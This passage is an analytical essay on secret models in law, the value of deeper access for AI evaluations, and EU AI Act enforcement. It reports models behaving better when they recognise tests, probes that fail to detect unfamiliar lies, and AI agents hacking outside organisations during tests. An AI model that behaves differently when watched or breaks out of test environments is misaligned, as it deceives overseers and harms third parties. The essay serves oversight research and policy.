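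On paper, the order goes further than Portland Cement, because it covers influential scientific information even when an agency is not making a rule. Staff also need written permission from the head of the agency to withhold a model as part of their internal deliberations, which was roughly the FCC's excuse in 2008. But the order has exceptions for national security and confidential business information, and agencies need to publish only what they possess, so a vendor's secret code could remain secret.

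The order does not give outsiders a right to sue over violations. Each agency handles complaints through a senior official chosen by its leadership. Critics say this lets political appointees overrule scientists. A court can make an agency publish evidence that undermines its policy, but an official who owes his job to the agency's leadership has much less reason to.

After the order, the White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies published their plans for following it that summer. The administration's own conduct soon raised doubts about how evenly it would apply the standard. In July 2025 the Energy Department published a climate report by five researchers its secretary had chosen, and the EPA cited a draft of it when it proposed to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Two advocacy groups sued, arguing that the researchers had worked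 in secret, in breach of the law on advisory committees. Publishing a model's code helps outsiders check the calculation but doesn't show why officials chose that model or those experts.

### People judged by secret models

Courts have disagreed more about models used to assess individuals. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores calculated by a secret method when sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and he received a six-year prison sentence. He could see his scores and check the answers and public records used to calculate them, but the company that made COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted that information.

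The court held that this was enough, as long as the score did not determine whether an offender went to prison or for how long. It did not require disclosure of the formula, but it did require sentencing reports to warn judges that the method was secret, that the scores described groups rather than individuals, that nobody had validated the program for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it might overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. These warnings are sensible, but a judge who reads them still doesn't know whether a particular offender's score is too high or by how much.

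A federal judge in Texas was less willing to accept a secret score in Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017). The school district used a private company's model to rate teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved, and could dismiss those with low ratings. Teachers could not recalculate their own scores. The district also conceded that it would not simply correct one teacher's score, because that would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

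The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the secret formula denied them a fair process. He did not order the company to publish it, because he reasoned that if a secret model makes a fair process impossible, the remedy is to stop the government from using the model and leave the trade secret intact. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

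New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett in a fatal shooting. DNA from two guns and a ski mask did not meet the criteria for traditional analysis, the Associated Press (2021) reported. TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a DNA mixture is to include a particular person's DNA, then identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on one of the guns and the mask. His lawyers asked to see the program's source code, but its maker called the code a trade secret and the trial judge denied the request.

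The appeals court overturned that decision in February 2021. It ruled that an independent expert could examine the code before the hearing on whether the evidence was admissible, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The clinic had filed a brief supporting disclosure. A defendant still has to show a particular need for the code, as Ankney explains in *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*, and the court can order the expert to keep it confidential.

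The court did not accept TrueAllele's many validation studies as a substitute for reading the code. Judge Fasciale wrote that "software is not immune from error", according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. In a later New Jersey case, prosecutors argued that the large number of tests of a rival program on known DNA samples were enough to show that it was reliable, and that most of the defence's experts had never tried the software.

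Validation studies directly measure how often a program gets the answer wrong, which is hard to learn from reading its code. But they can easily miss a rare fault. If a program fails on 1 in 1,000 DNA mixtures of a certain kind, a study of 300 such mixtures has about a 74% chance of finding no failures (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). A defendant whose sample is unusual therefore has good reason to want both the studies and the code.

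The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a much smaller decision in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was apparently good, which made the refusal hard to understand. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision.

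The Court of Justice held that a woman whose credit was assessed automatically was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025)). The company must explain the procedure and principles it applied to her data, but it does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a formula she could not follow would not be an adequate explanation. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides what she may see (Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025)).

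The model's role in each decision explains these differences better than the seriousness of the decision does. Loomis went to prison, yet he got less information than a customer who wanted a phone contract. The Wisconsin court treated his score as one consideration among many, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job over her scores, and TrueAllele produced evidence that traditional analysis could not. The Wisconsin court's approach relies heavily on judges being able to give a secret score only a little weight.

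### If the secret model is an AI evaluation

None of these cases involved a confidential evaluation of an AI model, so applying them to one is a matter of inference.

Suppose an American agency bans the sale of any AI model that succeeds in more than half of its attempts at a simulated attack, and relies on a confidential evaluation to set that limit. Under the radio ruling, the agency would probably have to publish the results, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. A developer could easily show that it had useful comments on the scoring rules, because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

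The agency would have a much better case for hiding the tasks themselves than the FCC had for hiding its staff's conclusions, because publishing the tasks could ruin the test or help an attacker. A judge might reasonably let a few named experts read the tasks in confidence, as Kanis was willing to allow, or might read them privately, as the judges did in the radio case. The agency would be in a weaker position if it had never seen the full evaluation it relied on, because it could not easily answer detailed criticism.

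An English regulator would also have to show that it had tried to get permission to disclose, which could be awkward if an evaluator's contract let the developer block publication. The regulator would then be in the position NICE was in with Kanis, except that the developer might benefit directly from keeping an unfavourable result secret. A regulator that rejected a finding by the AI Security Institute might have to explain why, if a court regarded the two bodies as similar in standing.

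American disclosure rules probably do not cover the most important official responses to Claude Mythos. The Treasury's warning to the banks in April 2026 was not a rule, so nobody had a right to see the evidence and comment first. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. Anthropic therefore probably could not have used Portland Cement to demand the evidence behind the June directive that led it to disable Mythos 5, though it might have had other legal arguments.

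The Dun & Bradstreet ruling would not help a developer see a secret evaluation of its model, because only people, not companies, have the right to an explanation. (The EU's AI law has its own confidentiality rules.) The ruling might help a customer if an AI company automatically closed her account because a misuse filter flagged her requests, and if losing the account affected her seriously enough. The company could tell her which kinds of request led to the decision without revealing the filter's code, but even this might help a real attacker avoid detection.

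The Houston judge's remedy avoids that problem because a court can stop the government from using a secret score without making anyone publish it. This works well when a school district can judge its teachers in other ways. It would be riskier if the score were the best available evidence that an AI model could help someone carry out a serious attack. The government would then lose its grounds for restricting the model while the danger remained.

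## Does deeper access make AI evaluations more accurate?

New Jersey's appeals court let a defence expert read TrueAllele's source code because tests of the program's outputs might have missed an error. Many AI evaluators want to look inside AI models for the same reason. They can measure what happens inside a frontier model while it answers, retrain it to see what changes, or question the people who built it, though they cannot read its weights as a programmer reads code. Developers object that such access is expensive and puts their secrets at risk. Whether a regulator should insist on it depends partly on how much more accurate it makes the evaluations.

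### What each level of access allows

Most discussions of access use the categories in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The table simplifies these categories and puts conversations with staff in a separate row.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to her own queries, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Scores on a test, and whether users can get harmful answers |
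| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | How close the model came to answering differently |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Whether a harmful ability is dormant, and whether the internals fit the answer |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Whether the test questions were in the training data, and what the developer's tests left out |
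| Staff | Conversations with researchers and engineers | How the company responds in practice when a model misbehaves |

The types of access in the last two rows can be combined with any of those in the first three. For example, an evaluator might have the full training records but only be able to query the model. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise called de facto white-box access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

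Labels such as "black-box" cover widely different kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues point out that black-box access to a version without safeguards is much more informative than access to the public product. Query limits may also leave an outside evaluator with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result. The researchers recommend assessing an evaluator's time and background information separately from her access to the model. On their scale, queries might be enough for a minor update, while a much more capable model might need full internal access. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

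### The case against queries alone

Outside audits of leading models had mostly used black-box access when Casper and colleagues argued that it was too weak for a rigorous audit, partly because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model fail badly. An evaluator who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but a service that handles 100 million similar prompts a day would produce it about 100 times a day. With white-box access, the evaluator can use the model's internal signals to guide the search instead of trying prompts at random.

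Queries also do not show which part of a system produced an answer. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter. The difference matters if the company later sells the model without the filter, or if someone steals the weights. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's behaviour on the tested cases without fixing the underlying fault.

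Retraining a model gives an evaluator another kind of evidence. Safety training may teach a model not to display an ability it still has. If a small amount of retraining makes the model display that ability again, the original score understated what the model could do.

While lobbying over the EU's AI law in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than "direct access to source code", such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their own paper is mainly a review of techniques. It shows that deeper access lets evaluators run more kinds of test, though it doesn't measure how many more correct conclusions they would reach.

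### Models that recognise tests

The argument became more urgent as models got better at telling a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that evaluators should now assume this affects every black-box result. Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from deeper access, but it has some good evidence.

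In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages about possibly being in a test, o3's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two experiments started from different rates, so the changes are more informative than the levels. The changes suggest that reasoning about a possible test was one reason o3 behaved better.

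A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and reading its reasoning would then miss this. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unstated test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated recognition. Using a newer method that translates internal activity into text, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time.

These results support different levels of access. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which a developer could give without revealing any weights or activations. The Mythos result required access to activations, and the developer itself produced it. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what a company's own testers had, unless the company can show that the evaluators do not need it. This seems a reasonable minimum, since the company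 has already built the tools.

Internal measurements can also be wrong. Nobody knows exactly when Mythos actually recognised a test, so it is hard to say whether 6.5% is too high or too low. An evaluator who studies a model's activations instead of its answers replaces one model-based estimate with another, and needs to know how accurate the new one is.

### How Goyal, Cen and Ho measured the value of access

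Goyal and colleagues tried to measure whether deeper access makes three kinds of audit more accurate. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do an auditor's job using only the information that auditor would have. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, with size standing in for the auditor's computing power.

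Goyal and colleagues increased access one step at a time. At the lowest level, a probe received only the model's answer. The next level added one or more numbers showing how strongly the model favoured that answer. Further levels gave the probe access to the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one closest to the output and working back. The researchers ran every combination of access, data and computing power 64 times.

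#### Fairness

The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap is 10 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probes 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for medium and large probes. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

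Simple statistics explain most of this. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, which an auditor with black-box access can already see, so her main problem is that she has too few of them. If a model approves about half of each group, an estimate from *n* queries, split equally between the groups, has a standard error of

√(0.25/(*n*/2) + 0.25/(*n*/2)) = 1/√*n*.

That is 50 percentage points with 4 queries and 10 points with 100. The hidden layers provide more information about each person in the sample but do not increase the number of people sampled.

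The result for computing power is less general. An auditor could estimate the gap by subtracting one average from the other, which takes almost no computing. The probes had to learn this calculation from examples, and some of the smallest had layers only one or two units wide when they received many queries. A real fairness auditor should probably spend money on data before computing power.

#### Manipulated answers

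In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's answer to the auditor's query with its answer to a different query. For example, the auditor might submit one loan application and get back the decision on another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this audit and tested whether the probes could tell honest answers from substituted ones.

Probes given only the final prediction did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries, since a yes or no looks the same whichever application it belongs to. On average, adding the strength of the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers discard.

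These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so even the probes with the most access made many mistakes. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes. Goyal and colleagues expect that a developer would find it harder to fake several layers consistently than to change one answer, but their experiment did not test this.

#### Lies

The third audit used four language models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The numbers are their sizes in billions of weights. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and the model also received a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probes had access to the question and the reply but not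 the instruction.

Here, giving the probe access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The table compares this gain with the gain from more data. Its upper left figure is calculated from the reported gain.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

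An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

A lie and an honest mistake can look identical in a model's output, but they may differ inside the model, because a model told to deceive has processed that instruction. It therefore makes sense that access to the internals helps. One layer near the output may already contain most of this information, in which case further layers largely repeat it. In the manipulation audit, by contrast, the missing information was about the input, and the layer nearest the input still added some.

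Results varied widely between models around this average. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. On Mistral, deeper layers kept improving the score, and more data could make up for missing layers. A regulator who set an access rule after testing Gemma would have required too little access to Mistral.

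The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds to 0.67 on new ones. In one new setting, pressure to avoid harm led models to choose a different answer from their usual one. The probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral there, about the same as guessing. Deeper access slightly worsened performance in this setting, and more training data often reduced accuracy on new kinds of lie.

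Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have learned to detect signs of an instruction to lie, which would be missing when a model lies for another reason. This should worry anyone who plans to use internal signals to detect deception in a frontier model, because evaluators can train a detector on lies they requested but need it to catch the dangerous lies that nobody requested.

### What the results say about frontier models

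The experiments are a better guide to how the value of access varies between audits than to how much access a frontier evaluator needs. The classifiers in the first two audits took five numbers as input, had three hidden layers and were trained on artificial data. The language models were realistic products but much smaller than today's largest models, and the researchers tested them on only one audit task, using benchmark transcripts.

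The researchers also had advantages that a real auditor lacks. They knew which replies were lies, so they could train the probes and check their accuracy. Their charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, while an auditor may get only one attempt and not know which replies are lies. But somebody may invent a better probe, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor with the same resources could achieve.

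The experiments' most important limitation for the debate over access is that they tested nothing deeper than a model's hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues did not test what auditors gain from retraining a model, reading its training data or talking to staff, and none of the three audits measured a dangerous ability such as hacking. Their finding of diminishing returns therefore doesn't show that Casper and colleagues or Apollo are asking for too much. Some earlier evidence suggests that the untested kinds of access matter. In an exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

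The results also give Google's 2021 claim some support, but only for audits that estimate a fairness gap, where input/output auditing was nearly as good as deeper access. Input/output auditing was useless for detecting substituted answers, and no number of extra queries would have changed that.

Regulators and developers could use such results to bargain. If a developer refuses to show any hidden layers, an evaluator trying to detect a familiar kind of lie could ask for 3,000 transcripts instead of 100. If the developer shows one layer, the evaluator may need far fewer. Goyal and colleagues sensibly recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together.

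### What developers fear

Deeper access takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues note that a long evaluation can also interfere with a release date. They suggest using standard procedures to reduce negotiation and assigning one employee to coordinate each evaluation.

The security objection is more serious for some kinds of access than for others. An evaluator who gets a version of the model without safeguards could use it to help with a cyberattack. If she can also examine the safety filters, her notes could help somebody else get round them. A developer has more reason to insist on a locked room for this material than for its internal test results.

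Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, to prevent leaks to competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed having their own employees observe outside evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second measure would also prevent the same people from comparing companies, and few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues describe another option that companies in other fields use, a "clean team" whose members see confidential material but take no part in competitive decisions.

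Precautions cannot fully resolve the conflict between company secrecy and evaluator access, because the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For example, details of a new training method might explain both why a model is better than its rivals and why it misbehaves.

### Secure facilities that have been built

Engineers have proposed facilities that would avoid much of this conflict by releasing an evaluator's findings but not the model. The basic technology is a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory so even the computer's owner cannot read it. Before either side sends anything, the chip signs a hash of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check that the hash matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends the model, the evaluator sends her questions,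 and the enclave releases only the results they both approve.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with Google that kept the evaluator's questions and the model's weights apart. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had ever processed, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. The AVERI test needed only one specialised Nvidia chip, and the encryption added less than 5% to the computing required. An earlier pilot in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute, had used GPT-2, an old and tiny model, and five rows of test data.

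The Google pilot improved privacy for confidential questions, but it did not give evaluators deeper access. AVERI got prompts and outputs, which is still black-box access.

It also required more trust in Google than the ideal version would. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not confirm that none of it could leak the questions, a limitation it knowingly accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave should protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude against them, but here the cloud company also owned the model under test.

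Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. They will also have to connect many chips securely before they can test the largest models, which do not fit on one chip.

### Designs for looking inside

Facilities that give evaluators access to a model's internals exist mainly as designs. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes one that would let an evaluator analyse internal signals without seeing the weights, and would control everything that leaves the facility. According to the paper, the secure hardware is ready for use, but the software that exposes the signals still has to be built and tested.

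Limiting how much data leaves the facility can make it practically impossible to steal a large model. If a model has a trillion one-byte weights and the facility releases at most one megabyte of results a day, an evaluator who used the whole allowance to smuggle out weights would need a million days, or about 2,700 years. But a megabyte is more than enough for a written description of how the company trained the model, so somebody would still have to review the results, and the evaluator and the company could still argue about redactions.

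*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that would reveal only an evaluation's final result to the developer and the evaluator. It could also prove that the evaluation had run on the right model and that the developer had repeated particular tests throughout training. This would help outsiders match safety results to products, the problem Abraham and Bucknall studied. It would be less useful for exploratory work, because the evaluator could examine a strange result more closely only if both sides had approved that in advance.

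The older alternative is on-site evaluation, which Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, regarded as the best format but unfeasible at the time. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, offered model versions from during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

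According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's own tests. Both visits are much longer than the six days outside researchers had for the Hugging Face investigation.

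Testing only the finished model in an enclave could not replace this work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot assess from the weights.

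The pilot still gives the assessors less access than an employee would have. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual property grounds and chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, while Transluce sees only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but says that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. If OpenAI decides which models and staff the assessors see, they may get very detailed evidence about the parts of the company that OpenAI is least worried about.

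## What can regulators make AI developers show?

OpenAI can decide what Apollo and Transluce see because both have access by agreement. The European Commission has had more leverage since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against developers of general-purpose models. Until then, EU regulators depended on companies to volunteer access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out in May. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

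### From questions to fines

Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model acting outside human control. The Commission has four powers to enforce this.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Two rounds of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
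| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | None |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Ask the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

A request for information is legally binding. The Commission must state why it wants the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But the developer writes the answers, often from tests it chose and scored itself.

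In an evaluation, the Commission or its experts run the tests themselves. This could matter a great deal for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended on how METR scored cheating. If officials asked the developer for the time horizon, they might get only the lowest figure. With access to the model, their own staff could run the tasks, read the attempts and choose the scoring rule.

The European Commission's *Article 92* describes two situations in which the Commission can evaluate a model. It can check whether a developer is complying if the documents it has received are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from its panel of scientific advisers. It doesn't have to request documents before investigating systemic risks, so it can avoid months of correspondence when a new model seems dangerous. In either case, the AI Office must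 first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

An evaluation also helps the Commission justify later action. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern. Without an evaluation, it can still tell the developer to meet its legal obligations or to restrict sales of the model, but it will have less evidence of its own to support the order.

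The maximum fine in the table comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage determines the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, although losing the European market would probably be a greater concern.

### Access on an employee's terms

Article 92 mentions access through APIs (connections that let other software query a model), source code and "further appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details.

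When the Commission requests access, it must specify the tools and components it wants and set a deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, so a developer can't comply with a connection too slow to run the tests. The access may include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This probably covers both techniques that revealed that models recognised they were being tested, since Anthropic read Mythos Preview's activations and Apollo edited o3's written reasoning.

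The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and can ask for more. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation. A query limit that left the testers with too few answers could break this rule.

This access goes well beyond OpenAI's pilot with outside assessors, in which the company can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property. But the access has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so a developer could reasonably object if the Commission demanded its weights just to check a score on a multiple-choice test. The regulation also doesn't guarantee private interviews with engineers, who may know more about how a company handles a misbehaving model than any document shows.

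The Commission can make a developer switch off logging that would record what the Commission's testers do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. Developers can normally keep a copy of every question sent to their models, and could use those questions to prepare the next model for the same test. Google's sealed computing environment solves this problem with special hardware. Switching off the logs is much simpler, but the Commission has to trust the developer to do it or check through its access to the hosting computers.

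Logs also help security staff notice a theft, and they would especially want to watch anyone with access to a model's weights. A sensible compromise would be to switch off logging when testers ask the model secret questions and leave it on when they examine the weights.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It also needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the law, for example through an inadequate risk assessment. This requires only that the evidence appears to show a breach at first sight, so officials can act on an estimate they have not fully inspected.

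Before the European Commission imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer can usually read the whole file without redactions, but they cannot tell their client what the redacted parts contain. Professor Kanis was willing to accept a similar arrangement for his fracture-risk equations. The Commission keeps its internal documents out of the file, and the regulation does not specify whether confidential test questions count as internal.

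The regulation also helps with unexplained redactions. In formal proceedings, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy and briefly describe each piece of information it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If a similar rule had applied to METR's November report on Anthropic, readers would have learned more about its redactions.

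### What the Commission has done so far

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission knew about the incidents before the public did; its officials said in July that both companies had informed them privately, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

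The Commission sent its first requests under the Act in late August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq explains that the Commission asked all of these companies about copyright and training data, but sent the safety questions only to developers of some of the most advanced models. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

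The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*). These are good questions to ask in writing because contracts and correspondence should contain many of the answers. For example, a developer cannot easily claim that it gave an evaluator a month if it gave her less than a week.

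On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

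If a developer doesn't have the information a regulator requests, it can answer every question honestly and still leave out most of what happened. Anthropic found its three incidents only by going back through its test runs, and OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack missed many that the outside researchers needed.

In Anthropic's incidents, its testing partner, Irregular, had set up the tests incorrectly and given the model real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Article 91 requests go to model providers, so the Commission would probably have to get Irregular's records through Anthropic or ask Irregular to share them voluntarily.

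The companies replied on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. ENISA had been testing Mythos 5 since September, but under an agreement with Anthropic, not under Article 92. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had therefore used only the weakest of them on safety, although it could have ordered an evaluation without opening formal proceedings.

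The delay may partly reflect doubt about whether the law applies. The AI Act exempts some research and development that takes place before a model goes on sale, and both sets of incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek adds that Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them.

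The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy. Hugging Face suffered a real break-in, and the harm was the same whether or not the agents responsible were already on sale. An exemption for research is much easier to justify when the research affects nobody outside the laboratory. But a court may read the exemption more literally. If it does, the Commission could not examine some models until after their release, even though Apollo argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose earlier in development.

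### When a developer must use outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate them. The commitment to use outside experts is in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose whether to sign, although Virkkunen described it as an obligation under the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Signing creates a presumption that a developer complies with the Act, while a company that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way.

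Under the code, a developer must have qualified, independent outsiders test its model for systemic risks, as well as its own staff. It may skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process. It may also skip it if it started looking for testers early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

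The exception for similar models is reasonable for a minor update, but the developer is the first to judge whether its model qualifies, and the answer can depend on which test it uses. A developer could have called OpenAI's o1 and o3 equally safe based on the multiple-choice virology test, but not based on the harder version.

The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is realistic, since few people can do this work. But a developer might also find no one because it offered only three days and insisted on strict control over publication. The Commission asks what access developers give evaluators, which should help it tell whether qualified people were scarce or the terms were poor.

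### What American officials can demand

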